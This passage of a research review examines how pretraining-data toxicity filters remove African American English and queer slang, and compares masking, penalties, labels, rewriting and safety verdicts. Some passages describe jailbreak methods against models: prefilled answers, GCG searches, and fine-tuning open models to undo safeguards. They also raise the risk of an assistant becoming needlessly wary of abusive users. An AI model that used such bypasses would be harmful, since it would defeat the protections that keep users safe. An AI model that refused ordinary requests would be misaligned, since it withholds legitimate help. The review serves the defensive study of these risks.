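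*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann et al., 2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. The hate classifier used to filter Dolma flagged 7.8% of them, and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.2%. HateBERT was trained on comments from banned Reddit communities, but this version was then trained further on ToxiGen, so the Reddit comments may not explain the higher rate. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but both classifiers also gave high scores to some drag slang with roots in African American and Latino communities, such as "throw shade".

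Knowing who wrote a text would help, but identity is hard to infer from the text. When volunteers from the queer community labelled some of the same examples, they agreed fairly well with the main annotator about whether a sentence was harmful (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less about whether its author belonged to the group (0.22). In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a model to predict whether people posting in Italian and Spanish were LGBTQ+, then used what it had learned to detect reclaimed slurs. It did no better than a strong ordinary classifier. Group members also disagree about these words, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) criticises automated moderation for failing to capture this variety.

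On a forum, the replies often show whether anyone took offence. Friends who trade insults for 20 posts and then arrange to meet evidently aren't quarrelling. A filter that scores each comment separately can't use this evidence.

### The C4 word list

The most widely cited figures on deleted AAE come from a study of a word list, not a toxicity classifier. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version whose developers had skipped the word list. The list, which somebody originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. Using the same dialect program as Sap and colleagues, they estimated how much of each variety it had removed:

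| Most likely variety | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| AAE | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Suppose that 1% of a corpus is in AAE and the rest is in white-aligned English. After filtering at these rates, the share of AAE would be

(0.01 × 0.58) / (0.01 × 0.58 + 0.99 × 0.938) ≈ 0.62%

The corpus would lose less than 7% of its documents, but AAE's share of what remained would fall by more than a third.

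Much of the removed text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed documents by subject, and only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups, while other groups covered medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 documents, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were not offensive or sexual. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues advise developers not to filter web text with word lists at all.

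Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count and got a similar answer. They found about 447,000 AAE documents in C4 without the word list and 281,000 with it, a fall of 37%. But when three native speakers of AAE read a sample of the documents that the dialect program had picked out, they found no identifiable features of AAE in most of them. The program was least accurate where it gave the highest probabilities. The readers found AAE features in 44.7% of texts given a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those given 90% or more. Many of the mislabeled texts were lists of search terms or the names of rappers.

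The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages that the program classified as AAE, and the rate for real AAE could be higher or lower. There is better evidence that filtering makes AAE less common. Deas and colleagues used a different program to look for 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "He at home", and all 17 were less common after filtering. The mix of features also changed, which could affect some regions and social classes more than others.

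### Newer filters, other varieties and other languages

Newer filtering methods seem to have a similar problem to word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that use models to judge language, toxicity or quality. On web pages, 13 of them gave lower average scores to AAE than to white-aligned English. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as a model of good writing. The count of 13 is only a rough guide, because the test used pages that the dialect program had rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and the native speakers had found little real AAE in such pages. The researchers also compared average scores, not the number of pages each filter would remove.

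In a second test, on texts of known origin, most of the filters rated transcripts of natural African American English (AAE) speech more favorably than AAE tweets or hip-hop lyrics. The filters may penalize performance and slang more than ordinary conversation, but few transcripts of such conversation are online.

Developers usually apply several filters in turn, which can compound the loss of AAE text. The C4 word list multiplied the odds that a document was in AAE by 0.58 / 0.938, or about 0.62. A second, independent filter with the same removal rates would reduce the odds to 0.38 of their original value. C4 had already passed through a language filter that kept only pages with at least a 99% probability of being English. According to research cited in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), such filters are more likely to mistake AAE for another language.

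The estimates by Deas and colleagues suggest that other choices can matter more than the word list:

| Corpus | Share of documents in AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu contains pages that a classifier rated as educational, and its share of African American English (AAE) is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. A developer who dropped every toxicity filter but kept an educational filter like this one would still lose nearly all of the AAE. Even the lightly filtered corpus contains very little AAE, so most of the shortage comes from what people publish and what crawlers collect, before any toxicity filter is applied.

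British English is under-represented in training data even though it isn't associated with toxicity. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted occurrences of 1,813 pairs of American and British variants in six pretraining corpora and 21 post-training datasets. American forms were more common in all of them. In C4, American spellings made up about 75% of the total. The share was higher in some post-training data, reaching 87% in one category of safety data. Toxicity filters are an unlikely cause, since lists of obscenities don't include British spellings such as "colour".

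Filters can also change which people a corpus mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on pages from Common Crawl and counted the named people in the text that each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Part of the gap between women and men comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women in the removed text. A word list based on hate speech removed much less, but one of its five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to".

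Their results also depend heavily on the cut-off. When they used Perspective to remove only sentences scoring at least 0.8, it removed 0.11% to 0.13% of the mentions of each group. A mild filter can evidently remove mentions of different groups at nearly equal rates. This is weaker evidence about dialect, since the harmless "I saw his ass yesterday" would still score high enough to be removed.

There is less evidence for other languages. Arnett and colleagues worked with old books and newspapers in nine languages and found that a classifier built for modern web text was too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". This problem comes from the texts' period and subject rather than their dialect. Nobody seems to have done a study like Dodge and colleagues' for the dialects of other languages, such as Spanish or Arabic.

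### What happens to the models

Removing text in a dialect from the training data should make a model worse at predicting that dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied a related problem. They tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic after pretraining, rather than filtering its data. These included further training on non-toxic comments and steering the model with a toxicity classifier. All four relied on comments that people had labelled.

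"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" compared GPT-2's perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English (AAE) and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high on the AAE versions. One detoxification method uses a second model to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text. At high steering strength, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. This is an extreme setting, but the gap between the dialects grew with strength for every method tested at different strengths. Steering with a classifier also multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned groups such as Muslims or gay people, compared with 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets.

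Crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. In their ratings, every detoxified model was more likely to produce off-topic text when the prompt was in AAE. Xu and colleagues warn that AAE speakers might have to change how they write to get good answers, a burden other users don't have.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* tested filters on pretraining data. Even without filtering, the model trained on C4 had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53, a perplexity of about 252) than on white-aligned tweets (4.77, about 118). Removing pages with high Perspective toxicity scores raised the loss on both, but more on African American English. Filtering had a similar effect on text about certain groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost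 equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but the model trained on filtered data did worse on the sentences about actresses.

The researchers then prompted the models with tweets in both dialects. They first used Perspective to estimate the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and then asked people to rate the toxicity of 100 continuations for each model and dialect.

| Model | Perspective: AAE | Perspective: white-aligned | People: AAE | People: white-aligned |
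|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective rated the continuations of AAE prompts as clearly more toxic, while people found hardly any difference. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because one uses the worst of 25 continuations and the other an average. The human ratings also have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so a modest difference is still possible. But the human ratings are a reason to doubt the gap in Perspective's scores and any filter built on those scores.

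Mentions of minorities also distorted the automatic scores. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". At that level of filtering, the raters judged most of the text with very high scores to be harmless. A developer who kept filtering to lower the score would mainly remove harmless text.

Perplexity can also hide damage of this kind. Suppose a filter checks a model's output and accepts any given text with a probability of at least *ε*. Welbl and colleagues prove that, for a text of *n* tokens, such a filter can raise the loss per token by at most

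−ln(*ε*) / *n*

The filtered model still gives every text at least *ε* times its original probability, and perplexity spreads the effect of that factor over all *n* tokens. If a filter rejected 99% of the model's 100-token texts about actresses and accepted everything else, the average loss per token on those texts would rise by less than 0.05, but the model would write about actresses only about a hundredth as often as before. A large gap in perplexity is therefore good evidence of unequal treatment, but unequal treatment can also produce only a small gap.

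Both of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Deas and colleagues, like Stranisci and Hardmeier, examined corpora and filters without training models on the results. We therefore do not know how much a filter's mistakes about AAE affect a current assistant. A large model may learn the dialect well from a small share of a huge corpus, and post-training may help or make matters worse.

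### Attempts to correct the classifiers

If biased classifiers cause the mistakes, developers could try to correct the classifiers and keep filtering. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tests several methods on the larger of the two tweet collections. One trains the classifier alongside a second model that is given only the dialect, to discourage the classifier from relying on dialect. Another trains the classifier only on the third of the tweets that are hardest for a classifier, since easy examples are more likely to reward shortcuts such as reacting to a swearword.

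The researchers also tried correcting the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets that had been labeled toxic into white-aligned English, and if a classifier rated the new version non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

| Classifier | False alarms on AAE tweets | Flagged tweets by white authors | Flagged tweets by Black authors |
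|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Discouraged from using dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Trained on the hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Trained on corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Correcting the labels worked best, cutting false alarms on African American English (AAE) by about a quarter with little loss of accuracy. But the classifier still flagged tweets by Black authors about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors, down from 1.7 times. The false-alarm figures are also hard to interpret, because the researchers counted false alarms against the original labels, which the correction was meant to fix. They warn developers not to use GPT-3's translations in practice, since its training data probably contained little AAE, and recommend hiring annotators who speak the dialect.

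Errors on friendly swearing were even harder to fix. The original classifier flagged 64.7% of harmless tweets that contained swearwords. The most effective method reduced this to 43.7%, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%.

More recent developers have changed what they ask annotators to label. Arnett and colleagues told the annotators of their classifier's training data to ignore slurs and offensive terms and to judge only whether a text expressed bias or encouraged violence. This should reduce false alarms on reclaimed slurs if the annotator, here mostly a language model, understands the rest of the sentence. Few developers publish enough detail for anyone to check their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms. They name Dolma's developers as an exception for testing their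 toxicity classifier on several varieties of English.

### Hostile text about the same groups

Filtering less also harms the same people, because much of the hostile text on the web is about them. Three AAE speakers recruited by Deas and colleagues read a sample of C4. They judged 28.9% of the AAE texts inappropriate for a model to write and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version without the word list, so the list had removed some of the text it was meant to remove. The exact figures are uncertain because the readers hardly agreed about which texts reinforced stereotypes.

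Some evidence also suggests that what a corpus says about a group affects how the model treats that group. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to a model pretrained on C4, each asking which of two people from different ethnic groups had done something good or bad. "Jewish" was among the groups the model treated most favourably, and "Arab" was among those it treated least favourably. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This is a correlation across only two groups, and Dodge and colleagues don't claim that the text caused the bias.

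Veloso and colleagues found that, among models trained on 25 different mixtures of data, those better at predicting queer slang tended to be more biased against queer people. The correlation was weak (−0.34 between bias and how badly a model predicted the slang, *p* = 0.09) and could be due to chance. Their explanation is that much of the queer slang in corpora comes from hostile or ignorant outsiders. When they further trained a small model on their own collection of harmless slang written by members of the queer community, its bias fell for every group they tested. The kind of text may therefore matter more than the quantity.

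The same applies to African American English (AAE). The readers found features of AAE in some C4 texts, but they thought 51% of those texts were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others were company advertisements or forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. At least 12% of the C4 documents that the dialect program picked out overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. Such lyrics are a real part of Black culture but a poor guide to how an AAE speaker would ask an assistant about a tax form.

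Keeping hostile threads to preserve their dialect could make the problem worse if other filters still remove most civil documents in African American English (AAE). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crawl contains 1,000 AAE documents, 50 of them hostile threads. If a developer keeps all the hostile threads but other filters leave only 50 of the 950 civil documents, hostile threads rise from 5% of the AAE documents to 50%. A model trained on this corpus could learn to associate the dialect with quarrels, and might answer a polite question in AAE more warily than the same question in another variety of English.

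This objection doesn't excuse a filter that removes civil AAE by mistake. The people whose speech it removes would gain much more from a filter that kept civil AAE and still removed abuse than from one that let both through. They also may not want a model to imitate them. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in white-aligned English to ones that replied in AAE. Those users need a model to understand what they write, and it would learn more about that from everyday conversation than from a flame war.

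## What can developers do besides keeping or deleting hostile text?

Developers have known for years that toxicity filters have drawbacks. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its developers said they had done little filtering beyond leaving out sites with a lot of personal information. They wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and they worried that more filtering would accidentally erase demographic groups from the data. They also thought the chat version had needed fewer safety examples because they had filtered so little.

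Filtering has since become normal. Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies filter some data as part of their safety work but disclose little about it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* notes that the developers of Llama 3 and of Google's Gemma models did not disclose their exact criteria. Developers of open projects disclose more. Those of Apertus state that they filtered their pretraining data for toxic content, and those of Dolma removed whole documents in some cases and only the toxic passages in others. Dolma 3, the corpus behind OLMo 3, still contains plenty of text that a harm classifier flags. In the sample that Minder and colleagues used, documents rated 3 or higher out of 5 held 5.5% of the tokens, though many of those ratings were false alarms.

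Deleting only the toxic passage damages a conversation because the replies to it lose their context. Suppose someone on a home-repair forum asks a polite question about damp walls, someone answers "You're an idiot", and the next post is "There's no need to be rude." Without the insult, that post directly follows the question, and the model learns that people complain of rudeness when nobody has been rude. Several research groups have therefore tried leaving hostile text in place and changing what the model learns from it.

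### Training a model to read insults but not write them

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* calls its method SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier first marks each token as high-risk (*l* = 1) or low-risk (*l* = 0). The model reads every token, but ordinary next-token training applies only to the low-risk ones. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to token *i* after reading everything before it, the loss for a document is

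*L* = −Σ [(1 − *l*ᵢ) log *p*ᵢ + *l*ᵢ *f*ᵢ]

In the masked version, *f*ᵢ is 0, so high-risk tokens add nothing to the loss. In the unlikelihood version, *f*ᵢ is log(1 − *p*ᵢ), so the loss rises when the model makes a high-risk token more probable.

Take the insult "What an idiot" and the calm reply "Let's check again", and treat each word as one token. Suppose the model gives the three words of the insult probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the words of the reply 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

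| Training | Loss on the insult | Loss on the reply | Total | Change if "idiot" rises from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.12 | 3.91 | 9.03 | −1.61 |
| Masked | 0 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.69 | 3.91 | 4.60 | +0.59 |

As the last column shows, ordinary training rewards the model for predicting "idiot", masking neither rewards nor penalises that prediction, and the unlikelihood version penalises it. All three still train the model to predict the reply with the insult in its context, which teaches it to recognise insults. Masking a whole document would lose this benefit, because the model would have no civil text to predict after the hostile text.

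The researchers tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B near the end of its pretraining. They replaced part of the last 4 billion tokens with about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Even in these documents, the classifier considered 97 million tokens civil and only 34 million definitely toxic, with the remaining 81 million in between. The researchers compared five versions and ran each method three times:

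| Version | Civil sentences | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity on new civil Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Reddit text added | – | – | – | 18.78 |
| Civil sentences only | ordinary | removed | removed | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary | 17.41 |
| Masked | ordinary | masked | masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | ordinary | ordinary | penalised | 17.91 |

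Ordinary training on all the Reddit text made the model much more toxic on 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Both SLUNG versions avoided that increase, and a probe identified toxic comments even more accurately from their activations than from the ordinarily trained model's. The model that received only the civil sentences got better at predicting Reddit text but no better at recognising toxicity. Developers do nearly the same thing when they cut toxic passages out of a thread, so this result also suggests that such filtering keeps a model from getting better at recognising toxicity.

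The unlikelihood version predicted civil Reddit posts worse than the other versions trained on Reddit text, apparently because penalising toxic sentences also pushed the model away from the site's ordinary style. When the researchers penalised possibly toxic sentences too, the model became slightly worse in general. Masking didn't have this problem, but it doesn't actively discourage hostility. In a shorter experiment, the masked model's toxicity still rose somewhat as the researchers added more toxic text, though by much less than with ordinary training.

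A second experiment gives cleaner evidence that a model can learn about something without learning to write it. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about fictional authors and treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. After ordinary training, 34.3% of the model's answers contained a name. Masking reduced this to 4.1%, although fully correct answers also fell, from 28.2% to 20.8%. Insults are a harder case because most of the words also appear in the model's other training data.

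Forum quarrels would pose problems for SLUNG that this experiment didn't test. The method needs civil text after the hostile text, but in a flame war the answer to an insult is often another insult, which SLUNG would mask too. The classifier would also probably mark a sneer like "How lovely that you read the leaflet" as low-risk, so the model would learn to write it as it would any other text.

### Hiding or penalising individual words

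Rathi and Radford also used masking in their work on token-level filtering, but to keep models from learning medicine, their harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They worried that masking would still let a model form useful representations of the medical words in its input, which is what SLUNG is meant to achieve. Their stricter alternative replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

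Their results suggest the worry was justified. To restore the missing ability by fine-tuning the largest filtered models on medical text, an attacker needed roughly four times as much text after replacement as after masking. In the refusal test, the improvement came from the placeholders, since the model trained with masking refused medical questions slightly less often than an unfiltered one. Masking evidently leaves a model with more knowledge of the hidden text than replacement does.

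Token-level filtering also harms other knowledge less than removing documents does. In models with 521 million parameters, it suppressed medical knowledge to the same degree with less harm to knowledge of biology. The advantage grew with model size. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

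This approach might suit slurs, which are at least identifiable words, but not mockery made of ordinary ones.

*IF-GUIDE* chooses which tokens to penalise by their effect on the model's behaviour, not by their wording. It estimates how much each training token raises the probability of known toxic continuations compared with harmless ones, and penalises at most 2% of the tokens. For those tokens, the loss is log *p* instead of −log *p*. This penalty is stronger than SLUNG's. Reducing a hostile word's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3 under *IF-GUIDE* but by only about 0.1 under the unlikelihood version of SLUNG, which hardly affects words that are already improbable.

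The researchers pretrained small models on a billion tokens of OpenWebText and compared *IF-GUIDE* with filters that replaced the removed text with clean text. The table gives results for a one-billion-parameter model. The toxicity columns show the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, according to a general classifier and one trained to detect implicit toxicity.

| Treatment | General classifier | Implicit toxicity | Perplexity |
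|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.56 | 18.7 |
| Word list | 0.45 | 0.46 | 18.5 |
| Toxicity filter | 0.36 | 0.41 | 18.6 |
| DPO | 0.43 | 0.41 | 19.1 |
| *IF-GUIDE* | 0.07 | 0.23 | 22.2 |

The toxicity filter reduced the general toxicity score by 40% but the implicit toxicity score by only 27%. This is one of the few direct signs that filters are worse at removing subtle hostility. *IF-GUIDE* reduced both scores much more but made the models less fluent, though only slightly when the researchers applied it to models that had already finished pretraining. The implicit toxicity was mainly stereotyping of social groups, so the result may not extend to sneers at individuals. The researchers didn't test whether the treated models could still recognise toxic text.

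### Labelling hostile text

A developer can also train on hostile text as usual but label it, so that the model learns to associate hostility with the label. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, based on a scoring tool's rating. To get civil text from the trained model, they started its text with the "good" marker and prevented it from writing either marker. Maini and colleagues report that this gave lower toxicity than fine-tuning in models of about 100 million parameters.

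Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, labelled longer pieces of text. They divided a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. For one set of models, they put a numerical label, such as "toxicity: 0.5", before most of the toxic samples. For another, they used a sentence, such as "This is a toxic post." They also added non-toxic labels in the same format to many of the samples that scored below 0.1. For comparison, they trained other models after replacing every sample that scored above 0.5 with a less toxic one.

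The table shows average changes relative to ordinary training across four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Recognition means detecting offensive posts given 32 examples in the prompt.

| Training | Toxic output, non-toxic label in the prompt | Toxic output, no label | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic samples replaced | – | −17% | +2.5% |
| Numerical label | −54% | about −11% | +1.4% |
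| Sentence label | −61% | about −7% | +1.3% |

The labels worked well only when the prompt contained one. Without a label, these models were more toxic than those trained after simple filtering. This is unsurprising because the model has learned to write both kinds of text and the prompt doesn't indicate which to write. An assistant's developer could add the label to every conversation, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out or use the opposite label to get toxic text. Li and colleagues used both types of label as baselines for steering in their 4chan study.

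Models trained on labelled text can also have trouble with text that has no labels. Korbak and colleagues suspected that their models did worse on one test of general ability because its text, written by GPT-3, had no labels and so was unlike their training data. Prabhumoye and colleagues guarded against this by leaving some samples of each kind unlabelled.

Surprisingly, replacing toxic text worked at least as well for recognition as labelling it. That filter affected only about 4% of the samples, and the researchers filled the gaps with other text. In a separate test, they deleted the most toxic 2.5% of documents without replacing them, and recognition fell by 8%. It is hard to see why losing so little data would matter so much, and the result comes from a single model, so neither figure is strong evidence about filtering in general.

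Labels can also be wrong, and the mistakes affect dialects even though the developer deletes nothing. Only about 35% of the samples scored below 0.1 and so qualified for the non-toxic label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the corpus is in African American English (AAE) and that only 10% of AAE samples score that low. The share of AAE among the samples that qualify would be

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.35) ≈ 0.29%

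A model prompted with the non-toxic label would then write in African American English (AAE) less than a third as often as AAE appears in the corpus. It would still have learned to read the dialect, which is an advantage over deleting the text, but it would also have learned from the labels to associate much ordinary AAE with rudeness.

The size of the labelled unit matters for threads too. A label on 2,000 tokens covers a whole quarrel, including the posts of people who stayed calm, while markers on single sentences can separate an insult from the reply to it.

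### Rewriting hostile text or adding comments

Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful pages. In one example, the model turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The rewrite keeps the facts but little else from the original page.

The researchers considered the most harmful pages unsuitable for rewriting, so they turned them into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request. They then turned those dialogues into short educational texts about why such requests are wrong. In the test after fine-tuning on school maths, adding the refusals to the rewritten pages reduced compliance with harmful requests from 33.6% to 25.1%, and adding the educational texts reduced it to 20.0%.

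Finally, the researchers inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe text. As the finished model writes, a search method compares possible continuations and discards the half after which the marker is most probable. This reduced compliance with harmful requests to 8.4%. When the researchers introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, compliance was about 30%. The subjects of the refusals included harassment and discrimination, but the safety tests used harmful requests, not hostile conversations.

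In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) criticise placing markers at random points, because a marker may come before the text it is supposed to warn about. They propose regular verdicts instead. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier adds "safe" or "unsafe" after each one, with the type of harm. A signal to stop writing follows each unsafe verdict. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens prepared this way, then also added verdicts to the post-training examples.

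The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests under two attacks. In one, the attacker writes the first few characters of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. The other is GCG, the automated search for text that stops the model from refusing.

| Stage with verdicts | Answer already begun | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
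| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection came from post-training, and verdicts in pretraining helped only when post-training included them too. Verdicts in pretraining also improved the recognition of unsafe responses. The model trained with verdicts at both stages caught 91% of them, compared with 80% for the model trained with verdicts only in post-training, though it raised slightly more false alarms. But the protection was fragile in open models. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, without the extra safeguards available only to a company that controls the model, it complied with 79.5% of harmful requests.

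Li, Tang and colleagues also show why removing or rewriting bad text may not be enough. They trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects, and treated questions about which drug would cause an injury as harmful. Even after the researchers removed every statement that answered such questions directly, a model could often work out the answer from harmless statements about side effects. When an attacker wrote the start of its reply, it gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time, compared with 7.6% for a model trained with verdicts. Similarly, a model that has read only sympathetic accounts of people humiliated over their spelling may still have learned what would humiliate them.

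These tests also covered only harmful requests. In a quarrel, SLUNG's most useful lesson is how a calm reply follows an insult, but this method would put a stop signal between the two. In post-training, the assistant's reply begins with a verdict on the user's message, so a model might treat an angry customer as a danger and stop helping. The researchers found that models rarely refused ordinary requests unnecessarily, but they did not test abusive ones.

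Minder and colleagues add first-person comments to training documents. They chose about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, including all those their classifier rated harmful and an equal quantity of benign text. At a random point in each, a language model given a written set of values inserted a reflection on the preceding text, averaging 53 tokens. In a thread where somebody mocks a man for asking about damp, the reflection might read, "He asked a fair question, and I would rather answer it than make him feel small." A model trained on this corpus sees both the mockery and an alternative to it, written in the voice that post-training later gives the assistant.

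In 3-billion-parameter models, adding reflections throughout pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas about AI by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. In 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on a fifth as much data, the reduction was only about 2 points. The larger reduction appeared only when the post-training replies expressed the same character as the reflections. The main tests covered stated values, moral dilemmas and harmful requests, so they don't show how the model would treat a rude user.

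In one of their smaller experiments, Minder and colleagues masked the harmful documents and trained the model only on the reflections about them. Most of the improvement in following the written values disappeared. Third-person comments also produced little of that improvement. Learning to predict hostile text may therefore help a model learn from a comment on it, which complicates the case for masking. However, these tests measured how well the model followed the written values, whereas the SLUNG experiment measured recognition and toxic output.

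### When to introduce these methods

Sam and colleagues trained models with the rewritten pages and refusals from *Safety Pretraining*, introducing them at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. Introducing the material after 20% gave the most durable protection when the researchers fine-tuned the models on maths and sampled from them normally. Introducing it at the start worked best when they used the search method that avoids the warning marker.

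Models that saw the material earlier also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, and the one that saw it from the beginning answered 12.7% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the one trained only on safe text. But models that started earlier also saw more of the material, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. The researchers point out that more material didn't consistently make the models safer.

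Minder and colleagues controlled for quantity by giving models the same reflections either throughout pretraining or only near its end. Including them throughout improved the models' choices in moral dilemmas more, by about 4 percentage points in the smaller models and 19 in the larger ones. Late reflections worked at least as well for resisting harmful requests. The best time to add reflections therefore seems to depend on whether a developer wants to shape a model's values or its refusals.

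Everyday manners may be more like values in this respect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer a model towards rudeness after less than 1% of pretraining, which is a reason to start early. However, nobody has varied the timing and measured the effect on tone.

### What the classifiers' mistakes would do

The methods differ most in what happens when a classifier is wrong. Perspective called the harmless AAE sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" toxic, and the last column below shows what each method would do with that sentence if its classifier made the same mistake. The other columns give measured results.

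| Method | Toxic output | Recognition | Effect on the harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | falls | usually falls | the model never reads it |
| Masking | little or no rise | improves | the model reads it but doesn't practise writing it |
| Penalties | little or no rise, or a large fall | improves with SLUNG, untested with *IF-GUIDE* | the model learns not to write it |
| Labels | large fall if the prompt has a label | about the same | the model learns to write it as an example of toxicity |
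| Rewriting | not measured | not measured | the model reads a corrected version |
| Verdicts | not measured | improves for harmful text | the model learns to call it unsafe |
| First-person reflections | not measured | not measured | the model reads it with a needless moral comment |

None of these studies measured how well the resulting models understood AAE or any other dialect, so the last column is inferred from how the methods work. Masking seems to do the least harm, because the model still gets the sentence and people's responses to it as input. Penalties and verdicts could be worse for AAE speakers than deletion, because they train the model to avoid or condemn the dialect, while deletion would only give it fewer examples to learn from.

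The alternatives to keeping or deleting hostile text still depend on classifiers. Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective, which they acknowledge is biased against marginalised groups. The SLUNG experiment used the classifier that had filtered Dolma, and Minder and colleagues selected harmful documents with the classifier from *Safety Pretraining*. *IF-GUIDE* depends on a classifier less directly, because it starts from only about 10,000 toxic examples and traces their influence, but it still used a classifier to select those examples and score the results.

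Missed hostility matters as much as false alarms. If a classifier misses a polite sneer, the model still learns it as ordinary text under deletion or masking. Verdicts also teach the model that the sneer is safe. Reflections have an advantage, at least in principle, because the language model that writes them has the thread up to that point and could detect that a reply misrepresents an earlier post. A developer could use a similar model to choose which sentences to mask. Whether such a model would detect contempt, or would wrongly criticise friendly swearing, depends on how well it interprets forum arguments, including those in dialects that filters may have removed from its own training data.
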